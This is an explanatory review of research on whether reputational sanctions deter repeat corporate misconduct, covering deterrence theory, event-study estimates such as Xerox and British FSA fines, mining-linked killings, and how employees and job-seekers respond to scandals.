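# Whether reputational sanctions deter repeat corporate misconduct

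## What a reputational sanction is and how its effects are measured

A reputational sanction is a loss, beyond any fines and damages, that outside parties impose on a company because they learned of its misconduct. Customers take their business elsewhere, lenders charge more interest, staff leave, and investors sell their shares. Courts don't order these reactions, but they interest regulators, who can inspect only a small share of the firms they oversee. Some regulators now publicise offenders in the hope of influencing firms they never inspect.

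*Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, a study of companies that had misstated their accounts, estimated that their reputational losses were more than 7.5 times their legal penalties. Yet according to *Predictors of loss due to pharmaceutical fraud*, many of the largest drug companies have been involved in health care fraud cases, some more than once. *Everlasting Fraud* (2024), which models how corporate fraud comes in waves, treats it as an enduring risk that regulation does little to contain. To explain why misconduct persists despite such large losses, we first need to establish what a firm loses when its reputation is damaged.

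### Reputation as better terms

Economists who study misconduct use "reputation" more narrowly than its everyday sense of what people think of a company. Karpoff (2020), in *The future of financial fraud*, uses "reputational capital" for the present value of the extra profit a firm earns because it deals honestly. When others trust the firm, suppliers ship on credit, customers pay full price without testing the goods first, and bondholders accept a lower return. A reputational loss is the part of that value that disappears when that trust declines, and it equals the present value of the lost sales and higher costs.

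A reputational loss depends on how a firm's counterparties behave, not on how the public regards the firm. Counterparties are anyone who does business with the firm, including shareholders and employees. If the public detests a mining company but its buyers and lenders offer the same terms as before, the company has suffered no reputational loss. An obscure maker of machine parts has suffered one if its two main customers have started to check every shipment, even if no newspaper ever mentioned the firm. Third parties, the people a firm harms without doing business with them, have no terms with the firm that they could worsen.

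Iacobucci (2014), in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, distinguishes two motives behind reputational sanctions, deliberate punishment and self-protection. A consumer who gives up a favourite brand on principle makes a sacrifice while everyone else shares any benefit, so each consumer has a reason to leave the punishing to others. A buyer who learns that a seller lies has a self-interested reason to go elsewhere. Iacobucci considers self-protection the more plausible force in commercial markets with many participants. Both are reputational sanctions in the broad sense, but they may not be equally dependable.

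### When misconduct pays

The usual starting point for thinking about deterrence is Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, where a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. For a firm, let g be the gain from misconduct, p the chance of exposure, F the legal penalty and R the reputational loss. Misconduct pays if

g > p(F + R)

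A large reputational loss can fail to deter misconduct if exposure is unlikely. Suppose a shortcut saves a firm $10 million, the chance of exposure is 20% and the legal penalty is $20 million. The expected legal penalty is $4 million, so with the law alone the firm comes out $6 million ahead on average. To deter the firm, 20% of the combined legal penalty and reputational loss must exceed $10 million. The combined loss must therefore exceed $50 million, of which more than $30 million must be reputational. If the chance of exposure falls to 10%, the reputational loss must exceed $80 million. At 50%, the legal penalty alone brings the firm to break-even.

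The formula is crude. It assumes indifference to risk, but Becker showed that people who like risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to an equal percentage increase in the punishment, while people who dislike risk respond more to the increase in punishment. It leaves out conscience and social disgrace, which Karpoff counts among the drawbacks of cheating. It also treats the firm as a single decision-maker. Iacobucci points out that managers have some freedom to act in their own interests, and a manager who expects to collect this year's bonus and leave before the misconduct becomes public will give R less weight than shareholders would.

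Using the same p for both costs is another simplification. Journalists or customers may know what a firm did even when nobody can prove it in court. In Iacobucci's model, everyone sees the conduct and only the legal penalty is uncertain. Misconduct is then profitable if g > pF + R, so in the example above a reputational loss of just over 6 million would be enough to make it unprofitable.

Iacobucci's main point is that the reputational loss, R, also depends on the expected fine, F. Suppose some firms can obey the law cheaply and others can't. If the expected fine is high enough to make only the low-cost firms comply, observers can infer that any firm that breaks the law is a high-cost one, and the reputational loss is at its largest. If the fine is so heavy that every firm complies, or so light that none does, conduct no longer distinguishes the two kinds of firm and has less effect on their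 reputations. A heavier fine may therefore raise or lower R. When only the low-cost firms comply, the high-cost firms still choose to offend, because compliance would cost them more than the expected fine and the lost business combined. The reputational sanction hurts these firms but doesn't deter them, which partly explains the puzzle.

### Why future profit keeps a seller honest

Klein and Leffler (1981) give the classic account of where R comes from in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They assume that no court enforces contracts and that managers don't value honesty for its own sake. A firm can make a good product or a cheap, minimum-quality one, and buyers learn which they got only after paying. If the firm cheats one buyer, every buyer knows by the next period, and none will pay it for high quality again.

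Even when word of cheating reaches every buyer, every seller will cheat if competition has pushed the price of the high-quality product down to its cost. An honest seller then has no future profits to lose, while cheating brings at least one period of profit. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than minimum quality.

A seller has a financial reason to stay honest only if buyers pay a price above cost. This premium gives an honest seller extra profit in every future period, and Klein and Leffler call the present value of that profit W2. The premium also makes cheating more lucrative, since a cheat sells shoddy goods at the higher price. W3 is the value of that one-time profit. The seller stays honest as long as W2 exceeds W3. At an interest rate of 5%, a premium that yields 1 million dollars a year indefinitely is worth 20 million today, so the seller would not cheat for a one-time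 gain worth less than that. At 20%, the same premium is worth only 5 million, which is why firms that discount the future heavily are hard to discipline this way.

A price above cost should attract competitors until the extra profit is gone. Klein and Leffler answer that firms compete by sinking money into things such as advertising and brand names. This investment works as a bond, because it loses its value if the firm cheats.

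For the deterrence condition, Klein and Leffler's model assumes a 100% chance of exposure and no legal penalty. Real customers react more slowly than the model assumes. Klein and Leffler acknowledge that a firm gains more from cheating when customers forget or when new customers have not heard about it. Their model also assumes that a disgraced firm cannot start again in the same industry under a new name. Karpoff adds that some customers keep paying the high price even after they learn of the misconduct.

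No firm in the model cheats while the premium is in place, so the model can explain actual offences only if something changes. Karpoff, following earlier work by the economist John Lott, points to changes in a firm's costs or demand that its customers cannot see. These can make cheating profitable while customers still trust the firm. Financial trouble is one example, and Karpoff predicted more fraud after the 2020 pandemic shutdowns partly because they had destroyed reputational capital and left many firms with less to lose.

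The same reasoning implies that a scandal can weaken the deterrent to repeat offending, though Karpoff does not draw this conclusion. A scandal destroys part of W2. The firm has a reason to reform if better conduct would win back its customers' trust, but if they have left for good, it has less to lose from further misconduct than it did the first time.

### Paying a cost and changing conduct

Researchers distinguish specific deterrence, a sanction's effect on the later conduct of the firm that suffered it, from general deterrence, its effect on other firms that see it. Either can occur without the other. For example, competitors may read about a damaging scandal and stop their own misconduct while the firm at its centre continues its own.

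The money a firm has already lost is gone whatever it does next, so the loss changes its later conduct only if it changes what managers expect from the next offence. Those expectations could change because inspectors now visit more often, because courts treat a second offence more harshly, or because managers had underestimated how many customers would leave. A large loss therefore doesn't prove that the sanction worked, and even a very large R is compatible with recidivism, a further offence by a firm already sanctioned for an earlier one.

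### Three research designs

Most estimates of reputational loss come from event studies. The researcher estimates how a firm's share price usually moves with the market, then subtracts that expected movement from the actual movement when the bad news broke. Suppose a company worth 10 billion dollars falls 8% on a day when market movements account for 1%. The remaining 7%, or 700 million, is what investors think the news will cost. If 150 million of that is expected fines and damages, and 250 million corrects a share price that false accounts had inflated, the reputational loss is the remaining 300 million. Any error in estimating the fines therefore distorts the estimate of reputational loss, and if rumours had already moved the price, the measured fall is too small. Above all, an event study measures investors' forecast of lost business and does not show how the firm behaves afterwards.

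Studies of conduct need a comparison group. A difference-in-differences study compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one. If violations fall from 10 a year to 6 at exposed firms and from 10 to 8 at similar unexposed firms, the estimated effect of exposure is a fall of 2 a year. This estimate is valid only if violations would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the scandal. That is a strong assumption because firms are often exposed in an unusually bad year, and their violations would have fallen back toward normal anyway.

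Regression discontinuity avoids much of that trouble by using an arbitrary cutoff. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020), the best-known example in this field, studies the US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). From 2009, OSHA's rule was to issue a press release about any workplace whose penalties passed a threshold of 40,000 or 45,000 dollars, depending on the region. A plant with a penalty of 39,000 dollars is much like one with 41,000, but the second is more likely to appear in the local newspaper. Since both have paid nearly the same penalty, any later difference between them is probably due to the publicity. OSHA never announced the threshold, so employers could hardly aim for a penalty just below it, and Johnson found no suspicious bunching of penalties on either side.

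OSHA's offices followed the rule loosely. In Johnson's online appendix, crossing the threshold raises the chance of a press release by about 20 percentage points. Researchers correct for this by dividing the difference in violations by the difference in the chance of publicity. If violations differ by 0.2 across a cutoff that raises that chance by 20 percentage points, the estimated effect of publicity is about one violation. The design measures this effect only for offenders near the threshold, and only about 1% of inspections ended in penalties above it.

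### Counting what inspectors find

All research on later conduct has to rely on detected violations, because nobody can observe the full number. Suppose a firm commits 10 violations a year and inspectors find 3 of them. After a scandal, the firm cuts its violations to 6, but inspectors, reporters and its own staff are now watching more closely and find 4. Recorded violations have risen by a third, although actual violations have fallen by 40%. If a firm instead responds by hiding its violations better, its recorded violations can fall even though its conduct has not improved.

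Raw counts of enforcement actions and lawsuits are weak evidence of how much fraud occurs, because they leave out frauds that nobody noticed. Karpoff notes that new enforcement actions by the US securities regulator over financial misrepresentation rose until 2003 and then levelled off or fell slightly, while investors' class action lawsuits reached a record 428 in 2019.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how many corporate frauds go undetected. When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, its former clients had to hire new auditors, and regulators, investors and reporters all examined them more closely. These companies had three times as much detected fraud as others, Dyck says in the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*. The extra scrutiny had uncovered existing frauds,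 though the number of cases alone could have suggested that the companies had suddenly become more dishonest. If Andersen's clients had originally been no more dishonest than other companies, only about one fraud in three comes to light in normal times.

Publicity can also change which firms OSHA inspects. The agency inspects some workplaces on a schedule and others after a complaint, a referral or a serious accident. Suppose a press release leads the most dangerous plants to fix their worst hazards. They then have fewer accidents and therefore fewer inspections, so they drop out of the data. The remaining plants were safer all along, which makes the improvement per inspection look larger than it was. To address this, Johnson looks separately at inspections that no event at the workplace had triggered.

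For the publicised workplaces themselves, the estimated effect depends considerably on which inspections are counted. Across all later inspections, workplaces with penalties just above the threshold averaged 1.40 fewer violations than those just below, which averaged 2.54, and a gap that size would rarely arise by chance. When Johnson leaves out inspections that followed a complaint, referral or accident, the gap shrinks to 0.64, and a gap at least that large would occur about 39% of the time even if crossing the threshold had no effect. The sample also falls from 468 inspections to 254, so the narrower estimate is too imprecise to show whether these workplaces improved.

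## Whether the penalty depends on harm to the firm's own customers and investors

If a firm's reputation consists of the good terms its counterparties offer, its losses from a scandal should depend on whom it harmed. An insurer that cheats its policyholders gives other policyholders a reason to leave, but customers of a paper mill that poisons a river have no such reason, because the paper is as good as before. If counterparties act to protect themselves, which Iacobucci considers the more plausible motive in large commercial markets, reputational losses should be heavy when a firm harms customers, investors or suppliers, and light or absent when it harms third parties.

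Studies of accounting fraud, financial regulation and pollution mostly support the prediction that the reputational penalty is larger when misconduct harms the firm's own customers or investors. A recent study of mining companies contradicts it. News reports had linked the companies' projects to the killing of activists. Most of this research measures reputational loss by subtracting other costs from the fall in share value.

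### The subtraction, using Xerox

Karpoff examines the case of Xerox, the photocopier maker, which had misstated its accounts. The stock market valued the company at $16.864 billion before the news came out and $11.864 billion afterward. Karpoff estimates that it would have been worth $15.725 billion with accurate accounts.

Shareholders therefore lost $5 billion in all. Of this, $1.139 billion corrected the inflated share price, and legal costs came to another $0.523 billion. The reputational loss, in billions of dollars, is what remains:

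5.000 − 1.139 − 0.523 = 3.338

The reputational loss is about 67% of the total and more than six times the legal costs. The market values before and after the news are observed prices, but what investors would have paid for Xerox if it had reported honestly is an estimate. If the right figure was $14.725 billion, the reputational loss would be $1 billion smaller.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, made the same subtraction for many more firms. They collected all 585 enforcement actions that US federal authorities began between 1978 and 2002 over false books or weak accounting controls, and had enough data to divide up the losses of 384 firms. For each firm, they added up the abnormal share price movements on the days when news of the case broke, from the first sign of trouble to the final settlement. The total was a loss of 38% on average.

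The estimate of how far false accounts had inflated a firm's share price was its largest annual write-off of assets after the misstatement ended, multiplied by the usual ratio of market value to book value in its industry. If a firm wrote off $10 million, and companies in its industry were worth 1.5 times their book value, the estimate would be $15 million.

Corrections of this kind explained 24.5% of the $152.5 billion that shareholders lost. Fines and class action settlements explained 8.8%, and Karpoff and colleagues attribute the remaining two thirds to reputation. For every dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar plus 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation. These figures are based on total losses across all firms, so the biggest scandals dominate them. The median firm paid no fine, so the legal share is even smaller in a typical case.

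Some of the variation between firms fits the theory. Reputation accounted for a larger part of the loss at firms that spent money on research or had large intangible assets. Such firms depend more on trust, because their dealings are hard to spell out in a contract. The evidence is only moderately strong, because chance would produce each result about 6 or 7% of the time if neither characteristic mattered.

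### What else the remainder can contain

The method estimates lost reputation by subtracting other losses from the total, so the estimate includes any loss the researcher forgot to subtract. This is most worrying when a company has faked its growth. When the truth emerges, investors write off the faked assets, but they also lower their forecasts and may pay a smaller multiple for the real assets. The method counts that extra fall in value as lost reputation, although it corrects a mistaken price.

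To test their estimate, Karpoff and colleagues raised the ratio of market to book value by half. The reputational loss was still more than five times the legal penalties. Based on their totals, the reputational loss would disappear only if false accounts had inflated share prices by about 3.7 times as much as they estimated. An error that large seems unlikely across the whole sample, though not at an individual firm.

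Other bad news often comes out on the same day. Shares in Platinum Software fell 64% when the company announced that it would have to restate its results and that four top officers were leaving. Some of that fall may reflect the loss of the officers. The choice of cases could also exaggerate the average loss. Most of these enforcement actions followed a conspicuous announcement that drew the regulator's attention. If a plunging share price made an announcement more conspicuous, the sample contains too many firms with large losses.

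Karpoff and colleagues also deliberately count some costs of getting caught as reputational loss, such as the time managers spend on the investigation and the price of new financial controls. A firm would bear these costs even if no customer or lender trusted it any less, so they fall outside the strict definition of reputational loss as worse terms from counterparties.

Other errors make the estimated reputational loss too low. About half of the 384 firms failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended, so the data omit any later falls in their share prices. Insurers reimburse some settlements, and others are tax-deductible, so the legal penalties cost shareholders less than their face value. Karpoff and colleagues conclude that they have probably underestimated the reputational loss. They may be right about the biases they list, but that doesn't show how much of the remaining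 loss comes from distrust.

### British fines and the victims' relation to the firm

The American cases lasted more than four years on average, and news leaked out along the way. British cases were a cleaner test until about 2011, because the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the country's financial regulator, normally kept an investigation secret until it had decided on a penalty. It then announced the offence and the fine together. British shareholders hardly ever sue over such cases, so investors had few further legal costs to estimate.

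Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, started with 341 announcements by the FSA and the London Stock Exchange. They kept only those about listed companies and their subsidiaries, then dropped cases where the news had leaked, the compensation was uncertain or other company news came out at the same time. They divided the remaining 40 cases by whom the firm had harmed. The table gives the averages over the three days around the announcement, as percentages of the firm's market value.

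| | Harm to customers or investors (26 cases) | Harm to third parties (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share value | −2.62 | +0.24 |
| Fine | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Compensation | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Change left after these payments | −2.31 | +0.43 |

Firms that had harmed their customers or investors lost far more than they had to pay. Firms that had harmed only third parties had no measurable loss, although their fines were slightly larger. The small gain in the right-hand column could easily be due to chance.

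Armour and colleagues estimate that the average reputational loss across all 40 cases was nearly nine times the fines. Their figures imply that it was about five times fines and compensation combined (1.41% of market value versus 0.27%), so these payments explain only a small part of what shareholders lost.

Armour and colleagues did not find that firms that had mis-sold financial products lost more than firms whose offence earned them little, such as failing to protect customers' data. The mis-selling firms should have lost more if the remainder were simply profit that a firm will no longer earn from a practice it has to stop. With only 26 cases, though, they could have missed a moderate difference.

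A bigger difficulty is that the two groups of cases also differ in the type of misconduct. Half of the third-party cases were failures to report transactions properly, and another four involved weak checks against money laundering. Ten of the customer cases involved mis-selling. Investors may have reacted little to the reporting failures because they were minor, not because the victims were third parties. Separating these explanations would require cases of serious harm to third parties.

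The estimate also depends on which cases are included. When Armour and colleagues put back 40 of the cases they had filtered out, the average fall for harm to customers and investors halved to 1.32%. This was no longer statistically significant on a standard test, though it was on a test based on the ranking of the falls. They also mention that Haslem, Hutton and Smith found smaller reputational losses in a large sample of American corporate lawsuits, perhaps because it included less serious cases. Ratios such as nine to one come from cases that a regulator thought worth punishing, and may be far too high for an ordinary lawsuit.

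### Lost contracts and pollution

Share prices reflect how investors expect a firm's counterparties to respond to misconduct. Cindy Alexander's 1999 study of federal crimes by American public companies looked for evidence of those responses. Customers more often ended or suspended contracts when the crime had harmed them than when it had harmed third parties, as would be expected if they were protecting themselves. This evidence does not depend on any estimate of what an honest firm's shares would be worth.

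Pollution is the standard case of harm to third parties. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly studied environmental violations by American companies in the 1980s and 1990s and found that share prices fell by roughly the amount of the legal costs when the news broke. The firms with the largest fines also had the largest falls. When the study excluded cases that first became public at settlement, about a fifth of the loss could be attributed to reputation, too little to distinguish from zero.

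To estimate a polluting firm's reputational loss, researchers have to subtract compliance and clean-up costs from its total loss, as well as fines and damages. In the cases with data, the average fine or damages award was about $13 million, while compliance and clean-up costs averaged about $94 million. A researcher who subtracted only fines and damages could mistake the cost of removing the pollution for a loss of trust.

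Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis. With the original data, they confirmed both the fall in share prices and the lack of a significant reputational penalty. With more recent violations, they found smaller falls and, again, no significant reputational penalty on average. If reputation adds little, as these results suggest, legal penalties are a polluter's main financial reason to stop. Average legal penalties had risen in dollars but shrunk relative to the firms' market values, so by this measure they had become a weaker incentive.

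The replication shares an author with the original study, and both rely on the same subtraction. Still, the result held in a later period, which makes it better supported than most findings in this field.

### Killings linked to mining companies

The killing of activists who oppose mines gravely harms third parties, who are neither the mining companies' customers nor their investors. In *The Value of Names*, Kreitmeir, Lane and Raschky collected reports of 354 such attacks in 31 countries from 1998 to 2019, with Peru and the Philippines the most dangerous. The researchers linked a company to a killing if news or human rights reports named the company or its mine. Being named is not evidence of guilt, and the killers may have been paramilitaries or others outside the firm. No court convicted or fined any company in the sample over a killing, so there are almost no legal penalties to subtract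 when estimating the reputational loss.

The named companies lost an average of 2% of their value, relative to the market, over the ten trading days after a killing, whereas on the self-protection account their share prices should barely have moved. Compared with other mining companies active in the same country, they lost between 2 and 2.8%. Comparing each company with a blend of others whose shares had previously moved in the same way gives a loss of about 6%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but all three methods show a loss. For the median company, the loss was more than $100 million.

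This loss is close to the 2.31% that British firms lost for harming their own customers and investors, although the British figure covers only three days. It also seems to have lasted. The mining companies' shares were still about 2.4% down after 90 days, though estimates over so long a period are much less reliable. In several studies that Kreitmeir and colleagues cite, by contrast, share prices fell after environmental disasters or other bad publicity and then recovered, which suggests that investors had overreacted.

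The fall in share prices depended heavily on publicity. When a killing coincided with a busy period for other news, Kreitmeir and colleagues could detect no fall. They also could not detect one at companies that had mines nearby but did not appear in the reports, so general unrest in the region is an unlikely explanation. Trouble at the mine itself is harder to rule out. Investors may infer from a killing that local opposition is fiercer than they had thought, and that permits or expansion plans are at risk. Protests peaked in the week of the killing and then declined, which is evidence against a long disruption, but investors may still have feared one.

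The best evidence that reputation was involved comes from how the companies' customers responded. In the June 2026 version of the paper, Kreitmeir and colleagues estimate that a company linked to a killing signed 19 to 21% fewer new contracts with customers from countries with strong civil liberties. They had estimated a 32% drop in the October 2025 version, so the figure is not settled. Customers from countries with weaker civil liberties did not buy less, and some may have bought more.

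These buyers had suffered no harm, and the ore was no worse than before. Some may have wanted to punish the company. Others may have been protecting themselves, because a manufacturer that buys metal from a notorious mine can lose customers or face questions from its investors. The contract data don't show which motive buyers had. The motive matters for deterrence because buyers who fear losing their own customers will stay away only as long as those customers are paying attention.

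The prediction therefore needs amending, since harm to third parties can cause a reputational loss if it is grave, the press names the firm, and the firm's customers have some reason to care. Most pollution cases probably fail at least one of these conditions. Even so, the losses have not stopped the killings. Companies that paid a larger share of a country's mining royalties were more likely to be linked to a killing, and Kreitmeir and colleagues suggest that local interests in this money sustain the violence regardless of share prices abroad. They present the link with royalties only as a correlation.

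### Carmakers and bribes

Two car scandals also seem at first to contradict the self-protection account, which predicts a larger penalty when a firm harms its own customers or investors. In 2014, General Motors recalled cars because of faulty ignition switches that killed more than 100 people. It had known about the part for over a decade and had endangered its own customers, yet its share price hardly reacted initially. Volkswagen's exhaust fumes mainly harmed the public, but its shares lost about a third of their value in two days in 2015, after US regulators revealed that its diesel cars had cheated on emissions tests.

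The comparison has two weaknesses. Volkswagen had also deceived its customers, who had paid for clean diesel cars and now owned vehicles that broke the law. The raw fall in its share price also includes the enormous fines and recall costs it faced. Unless such costs are subtracted, nobody can tell which company suffered the larger reputational loss. The two cases do show that the number of deaths is a poor guide to how investors will react.

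Foreign bribery is harder to classify. It harms the official's country and honest competitors, but usually not the company's own customers. *Corporate Reputation's Invisible Hand* nevertheless attributes 81.8 cents of every dollar of lost share value to reputation, after subtracting regulatory penalties and class action settlements. Losses were greater when executives took part and when the bribery took place in a less corrupt country. Kreitmeir and colleagues, by contrast, cite research in which the reputational penalty for foreign bribery is limited.

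Part of the disagreement may come from measuring reputational loss as the fall in market value that remains after subtracting fines and settlements. A firm that won its contracts with bribes can expect to win fewer once it has to compete honestly. This lowers its share price even if nobody trusts it any less, so the measure counts the lost contracts as reputational loss. Armour and colleagues tried to rule out this problem of forgone profits for British financial firms. It is likely to be worse for bribery, because the purpose of the offence is to win business.

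### Does a guilty plea cost more reputation?

US prosecutors often settle with large companies without convicting them. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, the prosecutor files criminal charges but does not seek a conviction as long as the company keeps to the terms, which may include a fine, internal reforms and an outside monitor. Critics such as the law professor David Uhlmann argue that these agreements lack the stigma of a conviction and therefore deter less.

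Alexander and Arlen, in *Does Conviction Matter?*, reply that the form of the settlement should make no difference if everything else about the case is the same. They reason that customers, lenders and suppliers want to protect themselves, and so care about how likely the company is to harm them in future. A conviction can therefore damage the company's reputation more than a deferred prosecution only if they learn something from it about that risk that they would not learn from a deferred prosecution.

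It could do so directly, through the facts that become public. But a guilty plea is also a negotiated settlement, and both kinds of agreement can contain the same admissions, reforms and account of the company's controls.

Outsiders might also take a conviction as a sign that the prosecutor has unpublished information. Alexander and Arlen doubt that they could infer much from it, because the factors most likely to determine whether prosecutors insist on a plea have little to do with the risk of another offence. A demand for a monitor or other intrusive reforms would be a better indication, and prosecutors can make such demands in either kind of settlement.

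The third possibility is that managers accept a conviction of the company in exchange for their own protection. Counterparties would then be right to worry, since the people responsible might still be in charge. Alexander and Arlen think such bargains should be rare, because prosecutors have instructions to pursue individuals, and because independent directors would breach their duties by agreeing.

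The government is also a customer, and a conviction can bar a company from public contracts. Here too, a conviction makes less practical difference than it seems to, because agencies can often exempt a convicted company and can exclude an unconvicted one if they establish the misconduct in their own proceedings. Prosecutors can also arrange for the guilty plea to come from a subsidiary that the ban would not hurt.

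This argument is based on reasoning, without a comparison of share prices or lost contracts after the two kinds of settlement. It is loosely consistent with the British finding that larger fines did not bring larger reputational losses, where the severity of the legal sanction also seemed to give investors little information. But Alexander and Arlen assume that counterparties learn the facts of a case whatever form the settlement takes, and the mining study suggests this may be wrong, since share prices fell after killings only when little other news competed for attention. If a guilty plea gets more press coverage than a deferred prosecution, a conviction could cost a company more simply because more of its customers hear about the crime.

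## How employees and job-seekers respond to a scandal at an employer

Workers can penalize an employer for misconduct by leaving, by refusing to join without higher pay, or by staying and pressing managers to change. When someone leaves, the firm has to pay to hire and train a replacement, and it loses what that person knew. When applicants are reluctant to join, the firm has to leave posts empty or pay higher wages. These losses build up over months, and the managers responsible feel them only through weaker results. Pressure from employees who stay can reach managers sooner, even before the public hears of the misconduct.

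Employees have a selfish reason to react even when the firm harmed only outsiders, because an employer's bad reputation can follow them to their next job. Their reaction therefore doesn't have to depend on who was harmed, the way customers' reactions often do.

### Leaving

DesJardine and Briscoe (2026), in *Seeking Greener Pastures*, used eight years of job histories at 735 large US public companies to study turnover after regulators penalised a company for harming people other than its shareholders. Penalties worth 5% of annual revenue raised turnover by 3.93%. The rise was more than 10% when the company had not committed that kind of violation before, or when violations occurred across more states.

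These are percentages of normal turnover, so the number of extra leavers is small. If a company of 10,000 people normally loses 1,500 a year, a rise of 3.93% means about 59 more departures. According to the Tuck School of Business' *Corporate Scandals Increase Employee Turnover, Study Finds*, replacing the extra leavers would cost a representative firm up to $10 million, if each replacement costs a year's salary. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the penalty would be $500 million, or 50 times as much. The $10 million leaves out lost knowledge, which could matter more if the leavers are, for example, the engineers behind a firm's main product.

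Job histories don't record why people left. Briscoe acknowledges this but points out that ratings of company culture on Glassdoor, a website where workers review their employers anonymously, fell as departures rose. Leavers also tended to move to firms with cleaner records, but this is weaker evidence of their motives than it seems, because most employers have a cleaner record than one that has just paid a very large penalty.

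Many departures after accounting fraud are layoffs rather than protests. In *Fraudulent Financial Reporting and the Consequences for Employees*, Choi and Gipper (2019) used US census records to follow 414,000 people who had worked at firms in about 200 fraud cases before the fraud began, and compared them with workers at similar firms in the same industry. Workers at the fraud firms were 12% more likely to leave their employer during and after the fraud. But while the fraud went on, these firms were shedding existing staff and hiring lower-paid newcomers, probably to show growth without a large wage bill. When the fraud came out, they cut jobs. The 12% figure therefore includes layoffs and can't be treated entirely as a reputational sanction.

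*The Economic Consequences of Financial Misreporting* reports that after companies corrected their accounts, employee turnover rose and staff held less of their employer's stock. Selling the stock suggests a loss of confidence that layoffs alone would not explain. There was also some evidence that employees began to react while the accounts were still false.

### Refusing to join

Salil Gadgil and Jason Sockin measured how job-seekers react to scandals in *Firm Reputation and the Labor Market* (2019). They looked at Glassdoor users who clicked on a job at a comparable company, such as Lyft, and checked how many also clicked that week on a job at the company with the scandal, such as Uber. Before the scandals, 3.9% of all these users did so, as did 4.8% of those with advanced degrees. The table gives the change in percentage points.

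| Weeks after the scandal | All job-seekers | Advanced degree holders |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 4–7 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| 8–11 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| 12–15 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| 16–19 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 20–23 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

At the low point, clicks were down by about 15% overall and by 27% among people with advanced degrees. Applications fell from 1% to 0.7%. After about four months, the drop in clicks was too small to distinguish from zero. Depending on when the scandal breaks, a firm that hires once a year could avoid the drop entirely or lose a whole intake of graduates. The estimates come from five companies (Equifax, Facebook, Uber, United Airlines and Wells Fargo), so one unusual case could shift them considerably.

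Two experiments measured what people say they would do, rather than what they actually do. In *Recruitment in Times of Crisis*, scandals over failed products made people less willing to pursue a job at a multinational company, and the company's social responsibility programmes may have done little to offset this. *Just Look the Other Way* (Antonetti, Crisafulli and Tuncdogan, 2020) found that job-seekers could be more forgiving of a company that dominates its market, especially if they were very keen to work in that industry. The most powerful employers may therefore be the least likely to lose applicants after a scandal.

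Gadgil and Sockin's findings on pay after a scandal changed between versions of their paper. The 2019 draft reported that base salaries were 1.4 to 2.7% higher in the years after a scandal, as would be expected if fewer people wanted to work for a disgraced firm and it had to pay more. The 2020 version, which Sockin (2021) summarises in his CV, reported that base pay was unchanged and variable pay, such as bonuses, was 6% lower. The least experienced workers lost the most.

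Makridis and Zhou similarly found, in *Firm Reputation Following Financial Misconduct*, that employees' opinions of their firms worsened during and after periods of misreporting. Yet according to their summary, *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*, average salaries did not change in the long run, and in the short run they fell for young, less educated and recently hired staff. On this evidence, ordinary workers get no extra pay for working for a firm with a damaged reputation. Smaller bonuses after a scandal offset some of the firm's losses, although Gadgil and Sockin also found that productivity fell.

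Henley Business School's *Getting paid when the books are cooked* describes research in which new chief executives received significantly higher pay for joining a firm caught in financial misconduct.

There is also some evidence that firms with unreliable accounts pay higher wages. *Another Price of Sloppy Bookkeeping* (Murray, 2023) describes work by Choi, Gipper and Malik, who found wages 0.9 to 2.8% higher at firms in the worst quarter for reporting quality than at those in the best. Workers at former clients of Arthur Andersen also asked for more pay after their employers corrected their accounts. They seem to have wanted compensation for the risk of losing their jobs, not for working with dishonest people. The higher pay is still a cost of bad accounting, but a firm could avoid it by offering secure jobs, without addressing other kinds of misconduct.

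### Who bears the cost

Corporate misconduct can lower the pay even of former employees who left before it happened. Groysberg, Lin and Serafeim (2017), in *Does Financial Misconduct Affect the Future Compensation of Alumni Managers?*, used data from a large executive search firm to examine 2,034 executives who changed jobs. Those who had left a company before it committed financial misconduct, and had not been implicated in it, were paid less in their new jobs than comparable executives. Choi and Gipper put the difference at 4 to 6%. It was larger for people who had worked in finance or held senior posts, and when the misconduct was recent.

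Groysberg and colleagues suggest that hiring firms exploit the stigma. A firm that pays for a background check may learn that a candidate is innocent, but its competitors don't see the result. The firm can therefore offer the candidate less, knowing that few others will try to hire them.

InvestmentNews' *Your pay could suffer in the wake of your company's corporate scandal* reports that innocent finance executives lose about 10% of their pay. Financial advisers who had left a job over their own misconduct also tended to take pay cuts of 10% when another firm hired them. These advisers were still worse off overall than the innocent executives, since only 44% of them found a job at another firm within a year. Being cleared of misconduct may not help job-seekers much. In an experiment described in *Employment Harm from Disclosure of Investigations of Workplace Misconduct and Sexual Harassment*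 (Hersch and Viscusi, 2026), participants opposed calling back applicants who had been investigated for misconduct, even when the investigation had found none.

In the 2019 version of Choi and Gipper's paper, workers at fraud firms earned about 9% less than comparable workers at other firms during and after the fraud. The bottom 90% of earners did worse than the top 10%, the group most likely to include the culprits. Workers who left before the fraud ended also earned less afterwards. This suggests that stigma caused some of the loss, because these workers were not competing for jobs with colleagues laid off when the fraud came out. Losses were largest where the industry had few other employers.

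The published version, Choi and Gipper (2024), puts the loss at "about 50% of cumulative annual wages". Walsh (2021), in *The Trickle-Down Tragedy of Corporate Fraud*, describes this as half of a worker's earnings over the following decade. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate. A shortfall of 9% a year over the nine years Choi and Gipper tracked adds up to about 80% of one year's pay, so the 50% probably means a total loss of around half a year's pay.

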